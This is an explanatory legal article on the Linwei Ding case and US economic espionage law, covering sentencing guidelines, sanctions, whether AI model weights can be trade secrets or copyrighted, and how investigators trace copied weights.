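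Prosecutors might have done better with a possession charge. The EEA punishes someone who possesses a trade secret knowing it was stolen, and the Department of Justice cited that part of § 1831 at the top of its superseding indictment. Ding still had the files in autumn 2023. If the indictment had covered those months, and prosecutors had told the jury that he was then keeping the files to benefit the Chinese government, they would not have needed to prove that he already had that intent when he uploaded them. The trial judge in *Agrawal* had similarly told jurors that intent to convert a secret could arise while the defendant still held it without authorisation. But Chang told Chhabria that the government had focused on uploading and downloading.

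A possession charge would have solved only the timing problem. Prosecutors would still have had to prove that Ding's plans amounted to an intent to benefit the Chinese government.

### Selling to a government and intending to benefit it

Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts on 20 August 2026. He wrote that the evidence "merely suggested" an intent, by late 2023, "to make money off the Chinese government", MLex reports. Nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that he meant to give trade secrets to anyone in the government. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) quotes the judge as calling this a rare trial in which prosecutors "managed to obtain a conviction despite lacking sufficient evidence" on an element of the crime.

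The espionage convictions were overturned because prosecutors did not sufficiently prove that Ding meant to help China's government or knew that his theft would do so. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says that prosecutors never proved he was working for China, but Chhabria himself had held in 2025 that they did not have to. A person who has never spoken to a foreign official can commit economic espionage by stealing a secret in order to help that official's government.

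There is a good argument that a seller does intend to benefit the customer. A city government that rents a faster computing service gets something useful, and the seller usually knows it. Section 1831 covers knowledge as well as intent, and it does not require the benefit to be free. Chhabria accepted part of this argument in 2025, when he let the case proceed because Ding allegedly planned to provide services to government bodies.

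On the other side, the test under § 1831 is whether the *offence* will benefit a foreign government. Ding's theft would have done so only if it helped Zhisuan build a product that a state body then bought and found useful. If a hope of such sales were enough, § 1831 could reach almost any thief who started a business in a country where the state is a large customer. The line between theft and economic espionage would then depend heavily on how much of a foreign economy its government controls.

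A profit motive does not by itself rule out economic espionage, since many spies work for money. An engineer who sells stolen chip designs directly to a foreign ministry intends the ministry to have them, even if he cares only about the payment. The case against Ding was weaker because prosecutors had no evidence that he made or planned such a sale, and because his interest in state customers appeared after the uploads. The timing is the stronger ground for the acquittal, because it would defeat the charges even if wanting a government as a customer counted as wanting to benefit it.

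### What proved a link to the state in earlier cases

Other defendants in § 1831 cases have had closer ties to the Chinese state, although close ties have not always produced a conviction.

| Defendant and year of trial | Main evidence of a state link | Result on the espionage charges |
|---|---|---|
| **Dongfan Chung, 2009** | Requests for technical information from Chinese officials, and his responses | Convicted |
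| **Lan Lee and Yuefei Ge, 2009** | Plans to seek money from a Chinese government research programme | No conviction |
| **Walter Liew, 2014** | Contracts to supply stolen technology to state-owned companies | Convicted |
| **Xiaorong You, 2021** | A state talent programme and government funding for the planned business | Convicted |
| **Yanjun Xu, 2021** | His job as a Chinese intelligence officer | Convicted |
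| **Fujian Jinhua, 2024** | State ownership of the company | Acquitted |
| **Linwei Ding, 2026** | Later plans to work with state bodies, and a talent programme application | Convicted, then acquitted by the judge |

This element was easiest to prove in Xu's case. He was an intelligence officer for China's Ministry of State Security who tried to obtain aircraft engine technology from a GE Aviation employee, and his job provided most of the proof of whom he intended to help.

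The case of Chung, an engineer who had worked on the space shuttle for Rockwell and Boeing, is a closer comparison because it also involved a gap in time. Much of the evidence of his contact with Chinese officials dated from the 1980s, but the espionage counts concerned documents he still possessed when agents searched his home in 2006. The Ninth Circuit upheld his convictions in 2011.

Chung had helped Chinese officials for years and had kept a huge collection of technical documents, so a court could reasonably infer that his purpose had not changed. Ding's prosecutors asked the jury to infer his state of mind in 2022 and early 2023 from his plans in late 2023. That inference is weaker because people often form new plans, and evidence of a plan does not show when it was formed. Chung's prosecutors also relied on possession, so they did not have to prove what he had intended when he first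 took each document.

Liew's case shows that a defendant can have a commercial motive and still have the intent § 1831 requires. Liew, a California engineer, obtained DuPont's secrets for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. According to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, prosecutors alleged that he supplied the technology to companies in the state-owned Pangang Group under contracts worth about $28 million. He plainly wanted the money, but his customers were state-owned companies paying for the stolen technology itself, and he was dealing with them while the scheme was under way.

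You's case looks more like Ding's. She was a chemist who took secrets from Coca-Cola and another employer about coatings for the inside of drink cans, and planned to use them in a business in China. Like Ding, she sought a place in a Chinese government talent programme. But her application was part of the plan to exploit the coatings, and government support helped to finance the business she was setting up with a Chinese company. Ding applied to his programme months after the uploads in the indictment had ended. A talent programme application can therefore be useful evidence of intent, but its value depends heavily on when the defendant applied and what role the government was to play.

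Ding's acquittal most closely resembles the failure of the case against Lee and Ge, two engineers in the same federal district. Prosecutors said the engineers had planned to use chip designs from their employer, NetLogic, in a start-up, and to seek funding from a Chinese government programme. The judge reasoned that prosecutors had to show an intent to benefit China, which was different from hoping to benefit from it. Chhabria made much the same distinction between helping the Chinese government and making money from it.

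Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese chipmaker, of economic espionage and conspiracy after a trial without a jury. Her one-page order did not discuss her reasons, the Daily Journal reports, so the acquittal is little help in interpreting § 1831. Prosecutors must still prove the theft, and the defendant's part in it, even when the link to a state is obvious.

### The collapse of the Pangang case

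Pangang Group, the customer in Liew's case, was the first Chinese state-owned enterprise charged under the EEA. In 2012, prosecutors charged it and three subsidiaries with conspiracy and attempt to commit economic espionage. Their evidence of state interest was much older and more specific than any in Ding's case. They alleged that the Chinese government had publicly made this method of producing titanium dioxide a priority in the 1990s, and that officials had enlisted Liew to obtain it.

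The companies resisted the case for years before it reached a jury. They first argued that prosecutors had not properly served them with summonses, and the trial court repeatedly agreed. Those rulings helped prompt a 2016 change in the federal rules that made it easier to serve foreign organisations. The companies then claimed sovereign immunity, which protects foreign states from many proceedings in other countries' courts.

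This claim seemed to require prosecutors to show that Pangang was close enough to the Chinese state to be a foreign instrumentality, while denying that it was close enough to be immune. *United States v. Pangang Group* (Collins, 2021) dealt with immunity under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act. Sidley explains that courts have read that statute to require direct majority ownership by the state, which the EEA does not require. A company can therefore be an instrumentality under the EEA without qualifying for immunity. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a second immunity claim, under common law, because the companies had not shown that they performed functions like those of a government agency.

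The trial began on 7 July 2026. It was due to last a month, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*, but on 13 July the Justice Department asked to dismiss the charges "with prejudice", which means it cannot bring them again. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley agreed the same day.

The government gave no reason for the dismissal. Sidley points to the difficulty of proving decades-old conduct that crossed borders, and to changes in the department's policy on China. Either could have contributed, but neither explains why prosecutors waited until the trial had started. The dismissal therefore should not count as a ruling that the state link was too weak, and it does not overturn Liew's convictions. The immunity rulings also still stand, which will help prosecutors if they charge another state-owned company.

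### The appeals

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (19 October 2026). Only the seven theft counts remain for him to challenge. He could again argue that the documents were not trade secrets, but an appeals court would have to draw every reasonable inference in favour of the jury's verdict. He could also contest legal rulings he lost, including the one on jury selection.

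Public reports do not show whether the government also appealed. The Justice Department did not immediately comment when Chhabria issued the acquittal. Prosecutors normally have 30 days to appeal, and a defendant's notice of appeal can start a new 30-day period. Ding was already appealing by 19 October, so the government's deadline had probably passed by late November unless a court extended it.

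If the government appealed, the Ninth Circuit would review whether the evidence was sufficient without deferring to Chhabria. The government would have to persuade the court that a rational jury could have found the necessary intent or knowledge by April 2023, or that the jury had properly considered the December downloads. If the government succeeded, the espionage verdicts would be restored and Ding would be resentenced. If it did not appeal in time, the acquittals are final, and the Constitution's ban on double jeopardy bars prosecutors from retrying him on those counts.

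## How are these crimes punished?

Courts have sentenced most insiders who stole technology to far less than the maximum. Linwei Ding faced up to 70 years in prison on his seven theft counts and received 364 days. Much of the gap comes from the federal sentencing guidelines, which base the recommended term largely on how much money the victim lost or the thief intended it to lose. That amount is hard to prove when the owner still has the files.

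### Ding's sentence

The jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts, which carried a maximum of 175 years in prison. The judge then acquitted him on the espionage counts, so he now faces up to a total of 70 years, plus a fine of up to $250,000 on each theft count, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Totals like these are a poor guide to the likely sentence. Judges usually let the terms for related counts run at the same time. The guidelines also group such counts and add up the loss, so dividing the same set of files into seven counts does not multiply the recommended sentence by seven.

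On 1 September 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, during which he could be sent back to prison for violating the court's conditions. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. One of these figures is presumably a typographical error.

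Chhabria probably chose 364 days deliberately, and immigration law may be the reason. Ding is a Chinese national, and a sentence of a year or more can turn a noncitizen's theft conviction into an "aggravated felony," which makes deportation very hard to avoid. Someone sentenced to a year and a day may get out sooner than Ding, because federal prisoners can earn up to 54 days off per year for good conduct only if their sentence is longer than a year.

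Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They calculated a guidelines range of zero to six months, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show Ding had intended any. They also pointed to Chhabria's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going. Prosecutors relied on the loss Ding had allegedly intended.

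The sentence was about twice the top of the defence's range. Chhabria may have accepted that range and gone above it, or calculated a somewhat higher range and stayed inside it. Twelve days earlier, his acquittal order had described the theft as disorganised and feeble, which helps explain why he went no higher.

The restitution is harder to reconcile with the claim that Google lost nothing, but an award of this size most likely covers Google's expenses in helping investigators and prosecutors. Restitution can cover such expenses as well as business losses.

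### How the guidelines turn loss into months

The US Sentencing Commission, an agency within the federal judiciary, writes the guidelines. Judges must calculate the range that the guidelines recommend, but since a Supreme Court decision in 2005 they have been free to sentence above or below it. Louisiana Law Blog outlines the calculation, which for trade secret theft works like this:

1. The judge starts with a base offence level of 6 and adds levels for features of the crime, above all the amount of the loss.
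2. The judge adjusts the total for matters such as the defendant's role or any obstruction of justice. A guilty plea usually takes off two or three levels.
3. The judge places the defendant in one of six categories according to criminal history.
4. A table converts the final level and the category into a range of months.

Loss can add between 2 and 30 levels, more than any other feature of an ordinary theft. The US Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), in force when Chhabria sentenced Ding, added 14 levels for a loss of more than $550,000, 16 for more than $1.5 million, 18 for more than $3.5 million and 20 for more than $9.5 million.

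Suppose a jury convicts Asha, the imaginary engineer from earlier sections, of copying her employer's chip designs. She has no criminal record. The designs cost $10 million to develop, and the competitor that bought them from her no longer has to spend that money. So far the competitor has used them to win one contract, which cost her employer $600,000 in profit.

| How the judge values the files | Loss | Levels added | Total level | Recommended term |
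|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm in the market | $600,000 | 14 | 20 | 33 to 41 months |
| Development cost saved | $10 million | 20 | 26 | 63 to 78 months |

Asha did the same thing in both rows, but the higher valuation nearly doubles her recommended sentence. If the FBI had arrested her before she sold the designs, and the judge accepted neither figure, the loss would be zero and her level would stay at 6, which carries a recommended range of zero to six months.

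The example leaves out other adjustments. For instance, prosecutors may ask for two more levels because an insider abused a position of trust, and many first offenders qualify for a two-level reduction.

The thresholds rose on 1 November 2026, two months after Ding's sentencing. The US Sentencing Commission had last adjusted them for inflation in 2015, according to its *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026). Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* reports that the 14-level increase now requires a loss of more than $750,000. Asha's $600,000 would therefore add only 12 levels, and her range would fall to 27 to 33 months. The law firm ArentFox Schiff suggested in *Inflation as Good News* that defence lawyers with sentencing dates before the change seek a postponement or ask the judge to take the change into account.

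### Why the loss is hard to fix

Under the guidelines, judges use the greater of the actual loss and the intended loss. Actual loss is the financial harm that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. Google still had every document that Ding copied, so any loss would have come from a competitor learning its secrets. To put a figure on that loss, prosecutors need something like a lost sale or a forced price cut, and they had no evidence that anyone besides Ding had received his copies.

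Development cost is easier to document because it appears in the owner's accounts. The guidelines' commentary allows judges to consider it, along with any fall in the secret's value, when they estimate the loss from a stolen trade secret. Development cost is a reasonable measure when a competitor has used the files to skip years of work, but it makes much less sense when nobody has used them, since the owner spent the money before the theft and still has what it paid for.

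Even then, a judge has to decide how much of the cost to attribute to the stolen files. The documents in Ding's trial described only parts of Google's system, and the whole system cost far more than those parts. Counting the full cost of Google's data centres would greatly overstate what Ding took, but there is no obvious formula for the right fraction.

Prosecutors can avoid some of these problems by proving the loss the thief intended. Law360's *Recent Trade Secret Cases Show Sentencing Disparities* quotes a 2020 ruling by a federal trial court in Pennsylvania that intended loss counts "regardless of whether the loss actually materialized or was even possible". By that standard, Ding's inability to run a start-up would not help him if he intended to take business from Google.

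Intended loss is difficult to prove because it covers only harm that the defendant purposely sought to inflict. A conviction for trade secret theft does not establish that purpose, because a jury can convict someone who merely *knew* that the owner would suffer. A thief who wants to get rich may not think about the victim's finances.

In the Pennsylvania case, Yu Xue, a scientist at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), formed a pharmaceutical company with Tao Li and others while still working at GSK, and they stole GSK documents containing trade secrets. Xue and Li each pleaded guilty to conspiracy. According to the appeal opinion on FindLaw, GSK undisputedly suffered no monetary loss, so the government asked for a longer sentence based on intended loss. The trial judge found that prosecutors had not proved the pair intended to cause GSK any loss, and the Third Circuit upheld that finding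 in 2022.

### The increase for helping a foreign government

The sentencing guidelines contain two increases specific to trade secrets, according to an article on JD Supra. The offence level rises by two if the defendant knew or intended that the secret would leave the United States. It rises by four, to at least 14, if the defendant knew or intended that the offence would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent.

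That minimum matters most when prosecutors cannot prove a loss. If Asha had copied the designs for a foreign ministry and the judge put the loss at zero, her level would rise from 6 to 14, and her range would rise from 0–6 months to 15–21 months. At a loss of $10 million, the four extra levels would raise her range from 63–78 months to 97–121 months, although the statutory maximum could limit the sentence.

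A judge can apply this increase to someone never charged with economic espionage, because facts at sentencing generally need only be more likely than not. But Chhabria had acquitted Ding of espionage, and since November 2024 the guidelines have generally excluded conduct of which a federal court has acquitted the defendant. The acquittal therefore probably also removed the four-level increase.

Prosecutors had a better case for the two-level increase, since Ding was raising money for a company in China and had booked a one-way flight to Beijing. But with no loss, the increase would only bring him to level 8, where the range for a first offender is still zero to six months.

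### Sentences in other cases

| Defendant | Stolen technology | Plea or trial | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Xiaolang Zhang** | Apple's car project | Guilty plea | 120 days |
| **Peter Kisang Kim** | Broadcom networking chips | Guilty plea | 8 months |
| **Linwei Ding** | Google's AI data centres | Trial | 12 months less one day |
| **Anthony Levandowski** | Google's self-driving cars | Guilty plea | 18 months; later pardoned |
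| **Chenguang Gong** | Missile detection | Guilty plea | 46 months |
| **Xiaorong You** | Coatings for drink cans | Trial | 14 years; an appeals court later vacated the sentence |

Levandowski's case is an obvious comparison because he also took files from Google and was prosecuted in the same federal district. In 2016, as he prepared to leave, he downloaded thousands of files from the company's self-driving car programme. Prosecutors charged him with 33 counts of trade secret theft. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, he pleaded guilty to one count, over an internal document that tracked the programme's progress, and admitted he had meant to use the document to benefit himself and Uber.

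He also agreed that a reasonable estimate of the loss was up to $1.5 million, which added 14 levels and took him from level 6 to level 20. Any higher figure would have added at least two more levels. With a three-level reduction for pleading guilty, and no other adjustments, his range would have been 24 to 30 months. In August 2020, Judge William Alsup sentenced him to 18 months, with a $95,000 fine and $756,499 in restitution to Waymo, the company that Google's programme had become.

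Alsup called Levandowski's theft the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen. He said that a sentence without prison would give "a green light to every future brilliant engineer" to steal, according to The Ghana Report's *He gets 18 months in prison for stealing Google files*. He let Levandowski start the sentence later because of the pandemic. Levandowski never served it because President Trump pardoned him at the end of his first term, according to CTech's *Apple's lawsuit puts OpenAI's AI hardware dream under scrutiny*. The pardon must have weakened any deterrent effect Alsup had hoped for.

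Zhang, who had worked on Apple's car project, received the shortest sentence in the table. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Criminal Minutes* (2024) record that the judge granted prosecutors' request for a two-level reduction under a provision that rewards defendants for helping the authorities. The judge also granted a variance, meaning a sentence outside the recommended range. Zhang paid no fine but owed $146,984 in restitution and forfeited laptops, hard drives and confidential documents.

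Kim's theft looks more like Ding's. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced*, Kim had worked for more than twenty years at Broadcom, whose products included networking chips for data centres. He took its secrets and went to work for a Chinese start-up. He was sentenced to eight months, so Ding's sentence was not unusually light for an engineer who took commercial technology.

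The US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced* says that Gong transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area, including technology for detecting nuclear missile launches. He received 46 months in prison, a $100,000 fine and an order to pay $77,408 in restitution. His restitution was about half of Zhang's, but his prison term was more than eleven times as long, so the amount of restitution is a poor guide to how seriously the judge viewed the crime.

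You's original 14-year sentence was much longer than the others. A jury had convicted her of economic espionage as well as theft, and the trial judge put the intended loss at more than $100 million. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit upheld her convictions but vacated the sentence because of errors in that loss calculation, and ordered resentencing. The 14-year term is therefore not a reliable benchmark for later cases, though it shows how much a large loss estimate can lengthen a sentence.

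### Sanctions on companies that were never tried

Prosecutors charged only Ding, but on 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five entities connected to his plans. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) identifies them as Zhisuan, the company Ding founded, and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that accepted him. The four are MiraclePlus's management company, two venture capital funds and a partnership that one of the funds wholly owns.

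The sanctions bar Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. The Treasury also added the entities to a list of foreign companies subject to selected restrictions. Unlike the better-known list of blocked persons, this one does not freeze a company's assets. The measures could hurt a venture fund that wants American investors, but they probably matter little to Zhisuan if, as Chhabria found, Ding could not get it going.

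The legal basis for sanctions is the US Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022*, which became law in January 2023. It requires the president to give Congress a list, at least once a year, of foreign people and companies involved in significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. The main ground for listing is knowingly taking part in such a theft or benefiting from it. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* explains that the theft must also threaten US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. The Act also covers those that gave the theft significant support, and entities that a listed company owns or controls. The president must choose at least five of twelve possible sanctions for each listed company.

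Officials make these findings themselves, without needing an indictment, a jury or proof beyond a reasonable doubt, so they can sanction a company in Beijing that would be hard to bring to trial in the US. They also do not have to show that the theft helped a foreign government, so Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts was no obstacle. A company can ask the government to remove it from the list or sue in a US court, but the sanctions normally apply in the meantime, and judges tend to defer to the executive on national security.

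There is little public evidence against MiraclePlus. Prosecutors said that Ding deceived the programme, and they offered no evidence at trial that he had sent it any of Google's documents. The State Department said the sanctions followed investigations by the Justice Department and the FBI, which may have evidence that the jury never saw. From the public evidence, it is hard to tell whether officials thought MiraclePlus knew about the theft or had merely supported the man who committed it.

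The government had first used the Act only eight months earlier. On 24 February 2026 it sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian broker of hacking tools, along with its owner and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Operation Zero was accused of trading in the stolen secrets, whereas MiraclePlus was an investor, and Ding applied to its programme four weeks after finishing the uploads for which the jury convicted him of theft.

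## Do model weights qualify as trade secrets?

Model weights can qualify as trade secrets, and probably do at any AI company that keeps them on its own servers with ordinary security. Publishing them ends that protection, and a leak can end it too if enough people copy the file. In Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), the legal scholar Camilla Hrdy answers the question with "Potentially". Her caution is sensible because the answer depends mostly on who can obtain the file.

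### Applying the definition to a weights file

The Economic Espionage Act (EEA) protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. A weights file is an unusual kind of information because no human wrote the numbers and nobody could learn much by reading them.

The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) lists "compilations", "procedures", "programs" and "codes" among the kinds of information that can be trade secrets. An archived Justice Department manual, *1127. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, calls the definition "very broad". In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley describe weights as in effect the "procedure" by which a model works. Trade secret law also does not require a human inventor, as Written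 Description points out, so it doesn't matter that software set the weights' values.

The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* is more sceptical, arguing that copyright and trade secret law both fit weights poorly, which leaves contracts as the only real protection. That seems too pessimistic about weights a company keeps secret, since they easily fit the definition of a trade secret.

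Many companies fine-tune a published model, which means training it further on their own data, and the result can still be a trade secret. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction, allows a novel combination of public information to qualify. A Chinese court similarly protected a recommendation algorithm, according to Wu and Zheng (2026), even though the defendant argued that it could not be secret because it used a published model. With fine-tuned weights, the secret would lie in what the company added, because anyone can get the published model.

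The value of a leading model's weights is easy to show, since a competitor with the file could offer the same model without paying to train it. Competitors also cannot readily work out the weights by lawful means. A company that trains its own model from different random starting values will end up with different weights, even if the two models behave alike. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reports that US officials accused Chinese firms of imitating models by training on the models' answers, but this method produces a similar model rather than the original file.

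This value can fade if anyone can download a better model for free, because the company may then struggle to show that a competitor would gain anything from its old one. Potential value is enough, but prosecutors would need to show some plausible use for the old weights.

Selling access to a model does not reveal its weights. Customers can see, for example, that a model translates Korean well without seeing the numbers that make it do so. According to The Legal Quorum's *Trade Secrets vs AI*, the Seventh Circuit held in January 2026 that a description of what software does is not a trade secret, but that the algorithms, source code and architecture behind it can be.

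### Reasonable measures when many people handle the file

A company's engineers need access to its weights to test them, a cloud company may host them, and a business partner may run them for its own customers. Weights shared in these ways can still be trade secrets, because the statute's definition of misappropriation covers people who learned a secret under a duty to protect it.

According to Written Description, courts give "great deference" to technical measures, such as passwords, and to contracts that restrict what users may do. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* recommends using both. The number of people with access does not by itself decide the question, since the jury convicted Linwei Ding even though Google allowed broad internal access. But a company that let every engineer download its weights would find that harder to justify, because most of them could do their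 work by querying the model.

Whether weights stored with a cloud host remain trade secrets depends heavily on the contract. Written Description contrasts OpenAI's enterprise terms, which contained mutual confidentiality promises in 2025, with its terms for ordinary ChatGPT users, which did not. Vinti and Choy (2026), in *AI Everywhere, Secrets at Risk*, warn that businesses can lose trade secret protection by uploading confidential material to outside AI services. A developer that stored weights with a host that had not promised confidentiality would run a similar risk, although encrypting the file would reduce it.

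Under the comment to the Ninth Circuit instruction, the government must prove reasonable measures to keep the information secret, but need not "prove a negative" by showing that nobody ever disclosed it. The defence can still produce evidence that competitors already had the weights, because the instruction requires the information to be "actually secret".

### Four situations

| Where the weights are | Are they still a trade secret? | Who could commit trade secret theft by copying them? |
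|---|---|---|
| **On company servers** | Almost certainly | An employee, contractor or intruder |
| **With selected testers under contract** | Probably, if the contract requires secrecy | A tester who keeps or sells a copy |
| **Published under a licence** | No | Nobody |
| **Leaked and widely copied** | Doubtful at first, then no | The original leaker, but probably not later downloaders |

In each case, prosecutors would also have to prove the EEA's other elements, including intent.

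Weights on company servers have the strongest protection. If Asha, the imaginary engineer from earlier sections, copied them to sell, her lawyer would have little basis for disputing their secrecy unless the company had failed to enforce its written controls. Federal Bar Council Quarterly (2025) advises companies to first define which aspects of a model they want to protect. This is easier with weights than with most technical secrets, because the secret is a single file with exact contents. Ding's lawyers could point to Google's patents, but a patent would not list a model's billions of parameters.

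Model weights can remain a trade secret after a company shares them with testers. Suppose a company sends a model to twenty university laboratories, and each agrees to keep the file confidential, use it only for safety research and delete it after six months. A tester who sells a copy breaches a duty of secrecy, and the statute lists such a breach among the "improper means" of getting a secret.

Trade secret status is more doubtful if the agreement limits what testers may do with the model but doesn't require them to keep it secret. It is also doubtful if the company approves thousands of applicants with little checking, because a defence lawyer could argue that any competitor could have got the file by asking for it. Meta's release of LLaMA to approved researchers in 2023 raises this problem.

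Publishing weights ends their trade secret protection because, as *Federal Bar Council Quarterly* puts it, "something that is public cannot be a secret". The developer can still hold trade secrets in how it made the model. Companies that publish weights usually keep the training code and data private, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of models with downloadable weights.

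Published weights are a poor match for ordinary software, because people who download them receive the very thing the developer would be claiming as a secret. Gershenson and Pope (2026) note in *Trade Secrets 2026* that source code can remain a trade secret after a company distributes the compiled program, which is the version that computers run, but buyers of that program don't receive the source code. The comparison to software works better for a company that ships encrypted weights inside a phone app, although a customer who lawfully reverse engineered the app would not be using improper means.

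A licence cannot make published weights secret again, so breaking one is not trade secret theft. The licence may forbid some uses, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers could enforce many of these terms. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and some US courts will not enforce a term that forbids copying material that copyright does not protect.

If model weights leak, later copying by other people does not undo the leaker's offence, because the weights were secret when the leaker took them. Whether the weights are still a trade secret when someone else downloads them depends on whether people who could profit from them already have them.

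A California appeals court faced a similar problem in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004). It overturned an order against one of the people who had posted DVD encryption secrets online, because the material had probably spread too widely to remain secret. The court accepted that an obscure or short-lived posting might leave a secret intact. By that reasoning, weights that sat on a little-known server for an afternoon could still be protected if the company had them removed, but weights that thousands of people are sharing could not. Charging an attempt would not solve this problem, because the defendant must have reasonably believed the information was secret, and that is hard to show for someone who followed a link in the news.

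### Why copyright is a weaker basis

Model weights may not be copyrightable. If they are, copyright would be the obvious fallback for published or leaked weights, because it does not depend on secrecy.

US copyright law requires a human author. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Stephen Thaler, who had named a machine as the author of an image. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* explains that works generated entirely by AI therefore still cannot be copyrighted, but that how much human involvement is necessary remains unresolved. The case does not settle whether weights can be copyrighted, because developers choose the data, the architecture and the training method. The Copyright Office accepts works that people make with AI as a tool if a human has "ultimate creative control", according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone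 Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

Henderson and Lemley think developers lack that control over the numbers themselves. They compare training to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, who decides how to carry them out. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also calls copyright in weights unlikely, relying on their article, but notes the lack of settled precedent.

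Weights are also functional, which helps a prosecutor under the EEA but is a problem under copyright law. The EEA expressly protects procedures and processes, whereas copyright does not cover any "procedure, process, system, method of operation".

The best counterargument is that a weights file may look much like object code, the ones and zeros of a compiled program. A federal appeals court held in 1983 that copyright protects object code even though people can't readily read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights. The distinction is convincing, although a court might give more credit to the choices developers make during training.

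A developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data, but developers mostly gather that data automatically and don't own it. Arguing that the weights contain the data would also help the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies for copying their work.

Even if weights had copyright, a criminal case would need more. Under 17 U.S.C. § 506, prosecutors must prove that the defendant infringed a valid copyright wilfully and did at least one of the following:

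- infringed for commercial advantage or private financial gain
- copied or distributed works with a total retail value of more than $1,000 within 180 days
- put a work being prepared for commercial distribution on a public computer network

Wilfulness generally means that the defendant knew the copying was unlawful, which is hard to prove when experts doubt that copyright protects weights. Asha's motive would satisfy the first item on the list. But the felony version of that offence requires at least ten copies worth more than $2,500 in total, so a single copy on a portable drive would be a misdemeanour, punishable by up to one year in prison. Posting unreleased weights online might fit the third item, but that item covers only certain kinds of work, and prosecutors would have to argue that weights are a "computer program". Their case would be stronger if the defendant had also taken source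 code, which courts accept as copyrightable.

Other legal systems offer alternatives. EU law gives EU-based database makers a separate right if they invest substantially in their databases, and Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* suggests this right might cover weights. The United States has no such right. In China, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled in March 2025 that a company had copied the architecture and parameters of a model that Douyin used to turn photos into cartoons. The National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that Douyin won under unfair competition law, not copyright. That was a civil case, and the EEA contains no similar general ban on unfair copying. Lawyers say AI companies are turning to trade secret suits partly because other protections are scarce, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits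 Become Popular Safeguard*.

### Proving where a model came from

The case against Asha would not require proof that anyone used the weights. Server logs and an identical file on her drive would show what she took. Investigators can check for an exact match by comparing the files' hashes, which are short strings calculated from their contents. If two files have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical.

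A hash is useless once someone alters the file, because changing a single weight produces a completely different string. Fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, and converting a model to a less precise format rounds them. An expert would therefore compare the numbers themselves, as in this invented example:

| Model | Three corresponding weights |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.5213, −1.3087, 0.0842 |
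| Fine-tuned copy | 0.5231, −1.3079, 0.0838 |
| Rounded copy | 0.5, −1.3, 0.1 |
| Separately trained model | −0.7720, 0.1465, 1.0311 |

A close match across billions of weights could not be a coincidence. A thief could make the comparison harder by reordering the units inside each layer and adjusting the next layer to fit. The model would give the same answers, but its weights would no longer line up with the original's until an expert reversed the reordering. A match may also have an innocent explanation if both companies fine-tuned the same published model. In that case, the expert should compare the changes each company made to it.

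Showing that a competitor's model derives from stolen weights is harder, because the competitor's weights are usually secret too. In Douyin's case, the court was able to compare the two models' layers, and the defendant offered no evidence of substantial differences. US prosecutors can get a warrant for weights held in the United States, but they may have no way to obtain weights from a company abroad.

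Without the file, they would need indirect evidence. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes how the self-driving company WeRide persuaded a court that a competitor had probably used its code. WeRide's expert said nobody could have independently developed the competitor's technology in the ten weeks after a WeRide employee left. In another case, a competitor's software had the same peculiar bugs as the original. Both kinds of evidence are weaker for AI models. Companies often release new capabilities quickly, and a newcomer can start from a published model. Two models may also share quirks because they were trained on the same public text.

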